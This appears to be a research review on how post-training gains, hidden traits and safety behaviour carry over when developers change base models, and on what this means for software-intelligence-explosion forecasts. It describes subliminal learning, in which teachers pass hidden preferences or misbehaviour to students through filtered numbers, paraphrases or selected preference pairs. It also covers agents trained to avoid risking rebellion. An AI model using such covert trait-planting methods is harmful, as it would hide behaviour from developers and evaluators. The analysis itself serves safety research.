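A word search can find goblins. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on a trait through text that never mentions it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, describe the original experiment:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers.
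3. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait.
4. A student, which is a copy of the same model without the owl prompt, trains on the numbers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Students trained this way chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud's team also fine-tuned a teacher to behave badly. Students trained on its numbers also behaved badly, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

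Cloud's team explained this by the starting weights that teacher and student share. Here is a simplified version of the argument. Suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. Its output on some input changes by about Jd, where J contains the output's sensitivity to each weight. The student has the same J. If it takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, its weights change by

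step = η JᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

d · step = η |Jd|²

When a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, imitating the teacher on any input never moves the student's weights against the direction of the teacher's change, and usually moves them along it. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to changes in those weights, so its step could point in any direction relative to the teacher's change. Copying a diff vector onto a distant base model fails for much the same reason.

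Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, studied the effect in a small network that recognises digits. A student trained only on random noise could still inherit its teacher's ability to recognise digits if both started with the same weights. When Chauhan and Shah varied how similar the starting weights were, the student's accuracy closely followed how similar its internal representations were to the teacher's (correlation 0.98).

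*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account for language models. A prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. The vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the altered numbers. The student learns a similar vector because that helps it predict the numbers, and the vector gives it a preference for cats too.

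The vector for a given trait affects numbers differently in different models. Blank and colleagues had OLMo 3 predict numbers that Qwen2.5 had generated under certain traits. Adding OLMo 3's own vectors for those traits made its predictions worse.

### How much a new base blocks

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which aspects of sharing a base model matter. Under many settings, they trained students on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured a particular animal, then counted the runs in which the student favoured that animal more than every control student did. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 6% of runs.

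| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |
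| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A rerun from new random weights, or a redesign, therefore blocks most, but not all, of the effect. The medians leave out the runs that didn't beat the controls, so the typical effect across bases is even smaller. Most of the Pythia models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfers between them often followed training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

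A base made by further pretraining may offer no protection. Tang and colleagues also paired checkpoints from a single Pythia run. Numbers from teachers based on the 85,000-step checkpoint had more effect on later checkpoints than on the 85,000-step checkpoint itself.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile even within one model. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and it depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, so an adapter isn't necessary in every model.

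### Traits that ordinary wording can carry

Ordinary sentences can also pass hidden traits from a teacher model to a student. Gisler and colleagues took a version of GPT-4.1 nano that favored dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences insulting dolphins. Students trained on these paraphrases still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. However, the teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, and only two of the five animals tested showed a strong effect.

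Traits pass between unrelated models more easily when the text is somehow related to those traits. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin through normal-looking text. Gisler and colleagues point out that this text kept some associations with its subject despite filtering, so a developer has a chance of finding them.

Stored preference pairs may be a bigger risk for a developer changing base models, because a biased selection of ordinary pairs can affect unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes scoring each pair by

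w = [log p(chosen | s) − log p(rejected | s)] − [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)]

where s is an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic" and every probability also depends on the original prompt. A high w means that the instruction makes the chosen answer relatively more likely. Training with DPO on high-scoring pairs increased the trait, and the effect reached different student models. No single pair has to look suspicious. However, an automated search for a prompt that described the data recovered the hidden trait, so a developer could screen old pairs before reusing them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a check after training, which identifies the trait from the student's adapter without access to the data.

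An old judge can pass on a preference through its scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), student models wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge model that favoured one animal scored them. In 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, text and animals, the student's preference shifted detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. In one typical case, the odds of naming one animal rather than the other differed by about 7% between students whose judges favoured different animals. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. A judge built on the old base might therefore pass on fewer hidden preferences to a redesigned successor, although old reward models have other problems.

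Results from on-policy distillation are less reassuring. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. Much of this transfer probably wasn't hidden, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every word, including "bear". When the student learned from only the teacher's top ten tokens, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one once the team excluded animal names.

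The training method also affects which visible habits survive. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) used a Qwen2.5-3B teacher told to answer only in Spanish. The student started answering in Spanish under most methods, but not under on-policy distillation with reverse KL. That measure weights each token by the student's own probability, so Spanish words that the student would almost never write hardly count. A developer could use this method to learn from an old model without copying its style, but it doesn't block every trait, since the trait in the bear experiments passed to the student under the same measure.

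Switching to a new base model therefore only partly filters out hidden traits, and it doesn't filter out habits that are visible in the training data. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each dataset and testing that model for unwanted traits. Those records would be most useful when the next model is trained from the old model's weights.

### Moving refusals to another model

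Most research on transferring refusal behavior between models uses models that share a base. For example, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair for models whose refusals were weakened by fine-tuning for a specialist field. The method takes the direction associated with refusing from the model's activations before fine-tuning and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights.

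*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weights from models that refuse harmful requests into their unaligned counterparts. Copying the MLP weights, which process each token separately, restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention weights. But the copied blocks interacted, so copying more of them didn't always help. *SafeGene* (2026) packages safety training as a reusable adapter, but adjusting its strength in each fine-tuned model still takes a few examples.

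*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) comes closest to testing a change of base. It swapped safety vectors between Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, which is possible because the models' internal vectors have the same length despite their difference in size. Each model became safer with the other's vector, without a significant loss of general ability, and the smaller model did better with the larger one's vector than with its own. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one pair of models, both from the same generation.

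None of these experiments tests whether refusals carry over from an old base model to its successor. The Llama 3.0 to 3.1 transfer doesn't either, because none of its six tests measures refusal. There seems to be no published figure for how much safety training is retained across such a change.

Retention could also be a misleading measure here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new base refuses 40% of harmful requests, old safety data raises this to 94%, and fresh data raises it to 99%. Retention is high, at 54/59 or 0.92, but the model trained on the old data answers 6% of harmful requests instead of 1%, six times as many. A developer should compare the failures that remain, and also check how often the model refuses harmless requests.

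Old refusal examples are text, so developers can use them to train any base model, and the goblin case suggests that habits in fine-tuning data carry over to the next model. But examples written for a weaker model may not cover what a stronger one can do. The Next Web reports that OpenAI added stricter filters for cyber risk with GPT-5.5 and delayed API access while it worked on further safeguards.

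### Training the same character into four models

Like a rubric, a written description of good behaviour can be reused with any base model. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested how well one training procedure could instil such a description in four models. They wanted agents that avoid large gambles, because such an agent might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of risking a rebellion. Their target values an amount of x dollars at

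u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Under this rule, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38, so the agent should prefer a sure $40. It should still take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

Dhoot and colleagues used on-policy distillation. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with the description in its prompt, so the developer needs only the description and a set of open-ended questions about risky decisions.

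All four models behaved similarly with the description in the prompt. After training without it, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B nearly matched their prompted versions on the main test, while Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B improved much less. The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off, whereas the Gemma models barely changed for the first few million tokens and then improved sharply. A developer who chose the training length based on Qwen might therefore have stopped training Gemma too soon.

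The Qwen students looked better when the questions changed form, for example when the choice was part of a larger task. The best students from the two Qwen models chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on example answers or preference pairs. Training also strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards, which was a side effect.

*Open Character Training* (2025) also applies one method to several bases (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and compares the traits each model prefers to express before and after training. Both projects compare different model families rather than following a character from one base to its replacement. Even comparisons across families are hard to find for honesty.

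### Repeating the safety tests

Developers repeat safety evaluations when they change base models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI ran its full set of safety evaluations on GPT-5.5, brought in internal and external testers, added tests of cybersecurity and biology skills, and collected feedback from nearly 200 early users.

Anthropic evaluates individual releases, whether or not the base has changed. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) covers areas including safeguards, honesty, reward hacking, sabotage and dangerous capabilities. Sonnet 4.6 has a separate card with its own safety-level determination.

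These evaluations measure how safe a finished model appears, but not how much of its safety carried over from the previous model. To calculate that, a developer would also have to test a version of the new base trained with no safety data and another trained with only fresh safety data.

Repeated tests can also miss an inherited fault that nobody thought to test for. Users and employees noticed OpenAI's goblins, which hadn't shown up as a falling test score.

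## Whether reusable post-training work adds up to lasting software progress

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend partly on how much post-training work survives repeated changes of base model. These forecasts start from a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which improves AI software and so makes the AI better again. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) counts algorithms, data, fine-tuning and scaffolds as software, and holds computing hardware constant. In this paper, software "doubles" when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware.

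Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, but progress slows down if r is below 1, even when AI does all the research.

### The time it takes to retrain

Training a leading model takes about three months, which seems to slow the loop. Tom Davidson estimated by how much in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note published for feedback.

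Davidson began with a theoretical case in which, ignoring retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. He thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining included, each new generation of AI takes two steps, improving the software and training a model with it, and the overall pace doubles only if both take half as long. Five software doublings halve the research time. To halve the training time, the developer uses one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute. That makes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

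This argument assumes that the steps happen one after another, but in practice researchers keep working while a model trains. It also assumes that a run with half the compute takes half the time. If developers can't divide training among chips well enough to achieve that, retraining slows progress much more.

Davidson also built a toy model in which AI that can do all AI research appears suddenly, at the end of a 100-day training run. In one version, all the compute from that run then goes to research, and every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half goes to research and half to continually retraining the AI. The table shows how long each version takes to reach infinite capability. Real progress would reach some limit first, so the times are useful mainly for comparing the two versions.

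| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long with a 100-day run and about twice as long with a 30-day run, far more than the 20% increase from the theory. The main reason is that training runs in the theory get shorter as progress speeds up, so they are already short when AI takes over research. In the toy model, they still take 100 days at that point, although software is improving about ten times as fast as today. A new algorithm can then do little at first for a model that has already trained for 100 days with older ones. The split of compute probably matters too, since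 halving the research budget slows research even if training takes no time.

Davidson concluded that retraining won't stop an explosion but makes one shorter than ten months unlikely, unless training runs already take a month or less, or unless improvements that need no new base turn out to be large.

### What neither version charges for

Most carryover falls under that last exception. Davidson says the version without retraining applies to better prompting, tools, more efficient ways of running a model and "perhaps also fine-tuning". He left these gains out of his retraining estimate and noted that they might allow very fast progress on a fixed base model.

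But in both versions, software improvements last once someone has found them. The version without retraining has only one base model, so improvements never have to be carried over to another. In the version with retraining, every earlier discovery keeps its full value as training continues. Neither version accounts for the work of repeating reinforcement learning on a new base, rewriting example answers or replacing tasks that have become too easy.

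One can extend the theoretical argument by adding post-training as a third step. If the same efficiency gains shorten pretraining and post-training equally, six doublings are still enough. If post-training needs separate improvements to become faster, the number rises to seven, which would still be a mild delay compared with the starting number of five. This extension assumes that post-training requires only time and that all of its benefits can be recovered.

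### A stock that loses part of its value

A simple illustration shows why partial losses matter more over many generations than over one. Let S be a developer's stock of post-training improvements, c the share that survives a change of base, and g the new work added in each generation:

next S = cS + g

If all the earlier work carries over (c = 1), the stock S grows by g with each new base model. Otherwise, it grows until the loss, (1 − c)S, equals the new work, g, and levels off at g/(1 − c). In the table, the developer starts with nothing and g is 1. The values of c are invented, because nobody has measured this share for a whole post-training effort.

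| Generations | c = 1 | c = 0.9 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | None | 10 | 2 |

After one change of base model, a developer that keeps 90% of its post-training gains is in almost the same position as one that keeps them all. After twenty generations at that rate, it has less than half the other developer's total.

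Using a single average for c can give a misleading ceiling, however. Suppose each generation adds one unit of work, half of which lasts indefinitely while the other half loses half its value at every model change. The lasting part grows by 0.5 per generation and the perishable part levels off at 1, so the total reaches about 11 after twenty generations and keeps rising. Using the average c for new work, 0.75, would give a ceiling of 4. The long-run total therefore depends mostly on whether some of the work lasts indefinitely. Written descriptions of good answers and methods for building tasks are more likely to last than adapters or stored answers.

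The developer also loses some improvement each time it changes base, so more frequent changes lower the ceiling on how much it can accumulate. If it produces 10 units of improvement a year and keeps 90% of its total at each change, the ceiling is 100 units with one new base a year. With four new bases a year, the ceiling falls to 25, because the developer adds only 2.5 units between changes. This complicates Davidson's theoretical argument, in which training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. A developer could respond by keeping a good base for longer, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o's base, or by producing new work faster.

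In an explosion, AI would produce more new work as the stock of post-training improvements grew. Suppose that each generation adds new work proportional to the existing stock S, say kS, and that a fraction c of the stock carries over to the next base model. The stock is then multiplied by c + k each generation, so it grows only if k is greater than 1 − c. New work must exceed 10% of the stock if c is 0.9, and 50% if c is 0.5. If improvements get harder to find, k falls over time, and growth stops earlier when carryover is poor. Imperfect carryover therefore doesn't rule out accelerating progress, but research has to be more productive to achieve it.

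### Upkeep and a fixed budget

A developer might keep every old improvement by adapting each one to the new base model. Suppose it has 100 person-weeks per generation, a new improvement takes 10, and adapting an old one takes 5. These numbers are also invented.

| Generation | Old improvements | Weeks of upkeep | Weeks of new work | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
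| 2 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 75 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| Much later | 20 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

Every improvement survives, but adapting old improvements eventually takes up the whole budget. The figures match those for c = 0.5 and g = 10, because adapting an old improvement takes half as long as making a new one. If adapting took one week instead of five, the ceiling would be 100 improvements.

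Real developers would drop the least useful items before reaching that point. Some items also need no upkeep because the new model works without them, as with most of the old system prompt that Anthropic deleted from Claude Code.

AI agents could make upkeep much cheaper. They can measure pass rates on a new base, retune prompts, have the new model rewrite old answers and look for faults in graders. These jobs have clear instructions and results that a program can often check, so AI will probably master them before it can do all of AI research. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* concludes that it can't yet, based on early results from the InnovationEval test, but this doesn't settle how much of the routine upkeep agents can already do.

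Company data could help, but little of it is public. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

Upkeep also includes checking for faults, and agents that miss one will carry it forward. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

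Even if labour becomes cheaper, repeating post-training on a new base model still takes compute, because the model has to make its own attempts at each task and the developer has to test the result. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, much as pretraining had by early 2023. If compute is constant, as in Forethought's scenario, each repeated run also leaves less compute for new research.

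Adding chips does not speed up every part of training. If a task takes an agent an hour and training needs 500 successive updates, each based on fresh attempts, the run lasts 500 hours, or about three weeks. More chips allow more attempts per update but don't shorten the hour. Developers can overlap updates with attempts, but the model then learns partly from attempts by slightly older versions of itself. Faster models and tools would shorten the run, but a more efficient training algorithm might not. The assumption that half the compute means half the time may therefore suit pretraining better than training on long agent tasks.

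### Measuring a gain in training compute

The illustration adds improvements together as if they came in equal units. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a unit that makes different improvements comparable, the compute-equivalent gain:

1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs without the improvement.
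2. Measure how well it performs with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without it.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. On those tests, its gain was therefore equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

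| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off compute, share of pretraining | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of question, none in translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
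| InstructGPT's training on human preferences | Over 3,900 in following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

These figures are historical, and the techniques they measure are now ordinary. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as five times the compute would, because extra pretraining helps with many tasks.

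A developer also can't assume that a gain measured on one base model will be the same on the next. For example, an improvement might have the same effect as using 5 times the compute on the old base, while the successor takes 10 times as much compute to train.

| On the successor | Value without the improvement | Value with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain stays the same | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| The successor already has the skill | 10 | 10 | 1 |
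| The gain grows with scale | 10 | 100 | 10 |

Multiplying old gains by new ones is right only in the top row. Davidson and colleagues didn't try to estimate how gains change with scale, but their evidence on step-by-step reasoning is mixed. Larger models usually benefited more in the original experiments, but the gains were smaller when the team repeated the calculation with results from newer models, perhaps because those models had already learned to write out their reasoning without a special prompt.

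### Old gains on a stronger base

Two 2026 releases from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, show this overlap. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.7, which Moonshot AI had already trained heavily. Two months later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes building on the same recipe and infrastructure to train the much larger Kimi K3.

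| Test | Kimi K2.7 | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |

Kimi K3 outscored SWE-1.7 on both tests before Cognition trained it. Adding SWE-1.7's lead over its starting model to K3's scores would have given a forecast of 56.4% on FrontierCode and 97.1% on Terminal-Bench. K3's actual gains were 5.8 and 4.5 points, about half as large as SWE-1.7's.

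Point gains may understate the effect of training on strong models, which have fewer failures left to fix. On Terminal-Bench, Cognition's training removed 32% of K2.7's failures and 38% of K3's, so the effect didn't shrink by that measure. On FrontierCode, the share of failures removed fell from 17% for K2.7 to 10% for K3. SWE-2's training also used a new algorithm that trains every level of reasoning effort in one run, so the reused parts of the recipe may have contributed less than these figures suggest.

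Pan and colleagues see their results as evidence against a "post-training ceiling", the idea that a heavily trained model has little left to gain. SWE-2 supports this view, since post-training also improved a second, stronger base model. The evidence on whether these gains accumulate is mixed. Cognition could reuse its ability to train models, but Moonshot's new model had already surpassed the level Cognition reached with the old one.

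A recent exchange between the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic helps separate progress in pretraining from progress in post-training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of loss, where lower is better, with Anthropic's index of general capability.

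| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely changed, so almost all of that gain must have come after pretraining. The index also rose from 130 to 140 across three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal losses.

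GPT-4.5 came out after o1 and had a clearly better base, yet it scored lower. A better base doesn't come with the skills that reinforcement learning gave an earlier model. The gap shows how much work a developer would have to repeat, though it isn't a failed transfer, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

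Pachocki's and Kaplan's views are compatible if reinforcement learning adds a lot to a given base model and a better base raises the level the trained model can reach. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers some support for this. The best performance developers achieved after post-training rose consistently with pretraining compute, while raw base models' scores were much less regular. The gap between raw and post-trained models depended on the task.

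The overlap between old post-training gains and what a new base model can already do will matter more if base models improve faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If this continues, developers will replace base models more often, and each new base will make more of the old gains redundant.

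OpenAI's gains may instead come from a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used compute it had been unable to exploit. This would explain the gains without any feedback from AI doing research, and it fits the earlier reports that OpenAI stayed on one base model for a long time.

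### Progress that depends on scale or on data

Forecasters usually measure software progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI gives a best guess that it falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. Most of the underlying estimates cover mainly pretraining, because developers publish too little about post-training compute. For post-training, the post lists an informal figure of 3 times a year from Anthropic, without reasoning, and a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests.

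A good part of this measured progress may depend on larger training runs. The post describes a comparison of the transformer with the LSTM, the network type it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that figure is very uncertain because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. If the pattern holds, one old invention can look like years of steady software progress as developers increase the size of their training runs. That source of progress would stop if compute were held constant, as in the explosion scenario.

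*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches a similarly sceptical conclusion from data on released models. Compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements made training 7.5 times as efficient. Differences between companies were larger, with some needing up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same ability. Performance also varied considerably among models from the same developer. If company know-how carried over reliably, that variation would probably be smaller, although experiments and specialised models could also explain it.

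Better data could allow progress without larger runs. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in every combination, using small models. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

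This is the clearest evidence of accumulation in pretraining, because it means a better dataset also helps models with a newer design. The finding may not extend to leading models, which are large enough to learn from mediocre text without much harm. It is also weak evidence about post-training data, because training on an answer that suits one model can make another worse. Patel and Han think AI researchers could speed up data work, since much of it is training models on different data and comparing the results.

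Epoch's author raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments alone might drive an explosion. Environments are among the easier things to reuse, but tasks that every model can solve don't help improve the next one. Lasting progress would require a growing ability to make harder tasks with reliable graders. The author thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before examining the evidence, because he expects compute to be a strong limit. He still gives about a 15% chance to software improving 100,000-fold in a year.

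### Estimates of speed and size

Forethought's August 2025 estimate is more favourable to an explosion. It puts the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. Software accounts for only about half of recent progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone would require about six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

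The simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Software can improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. The median for r is 1.2, just above the level above which progress accelerates.

That median depends heavily on post-training. Forethought started from a measured r of 1.4 in computer vision and doubled it to 2.8, because efficient training also allows more capable models. It then raised r to 4 to account for fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting. Finally, it lowered r to 1.2 with three adjustments, for constant research compute, constant hardware scale and ideas becoming harder to find.

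In the extreme case where post-training adds nothing lasting, the median estimate of r falls to about 0.8 if the increase for post-training is left out and every other step is kept in proportion. Forethought spreads its estimate evenly on a logarithmic scale from a third of the median to three times the median, so the chance that r is above 1 would fall from about 58% to about 41%. About half of the increase would have to carry over to keep the median above 1. All of these inputs are guesses, including the increase itself, but with these inputs carryover could determine whether the median is above or below the threshold.

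Retraining made almost no difference to Forethought's results. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. This is because most simulated explosions accelerate gently. At the median r of 1.2, software has to double about 20 times before the pace of progress doubles, so one extra doubling hardly matters. The model doesn't separate post-training from pretraining, so it can't show what happens if one of them loses value whenever the base model changes. No 2026 model of the explosion seems to separate them either.

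Recent benchmark trends give some idea of what post-training has done so far. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in November 2026 that progress on a broad index of benchmarks roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and at Anthropic in late 2025. Some people credit Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

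In both cases progress continued at a faster rate instead of making a single jump, which favours the view that post-training gains build on each other. But much of OpenAI's progress may have come on a single base model, where gains didn't have to carry over to a new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work, so part of the faster progress may be limited to the kinds of tasks developers trained for.

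In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) find suggestive evidence that r is above 1, but consider both the data and the usual models too weak to settle the matter. They recommend targeted experiments. For post-training, a developer could freeze its tasks, data, recipe and scaffold, apply them to three or four successive base models, and compare each result with a fresh effort of equal cost. This would give a first estimate of c.
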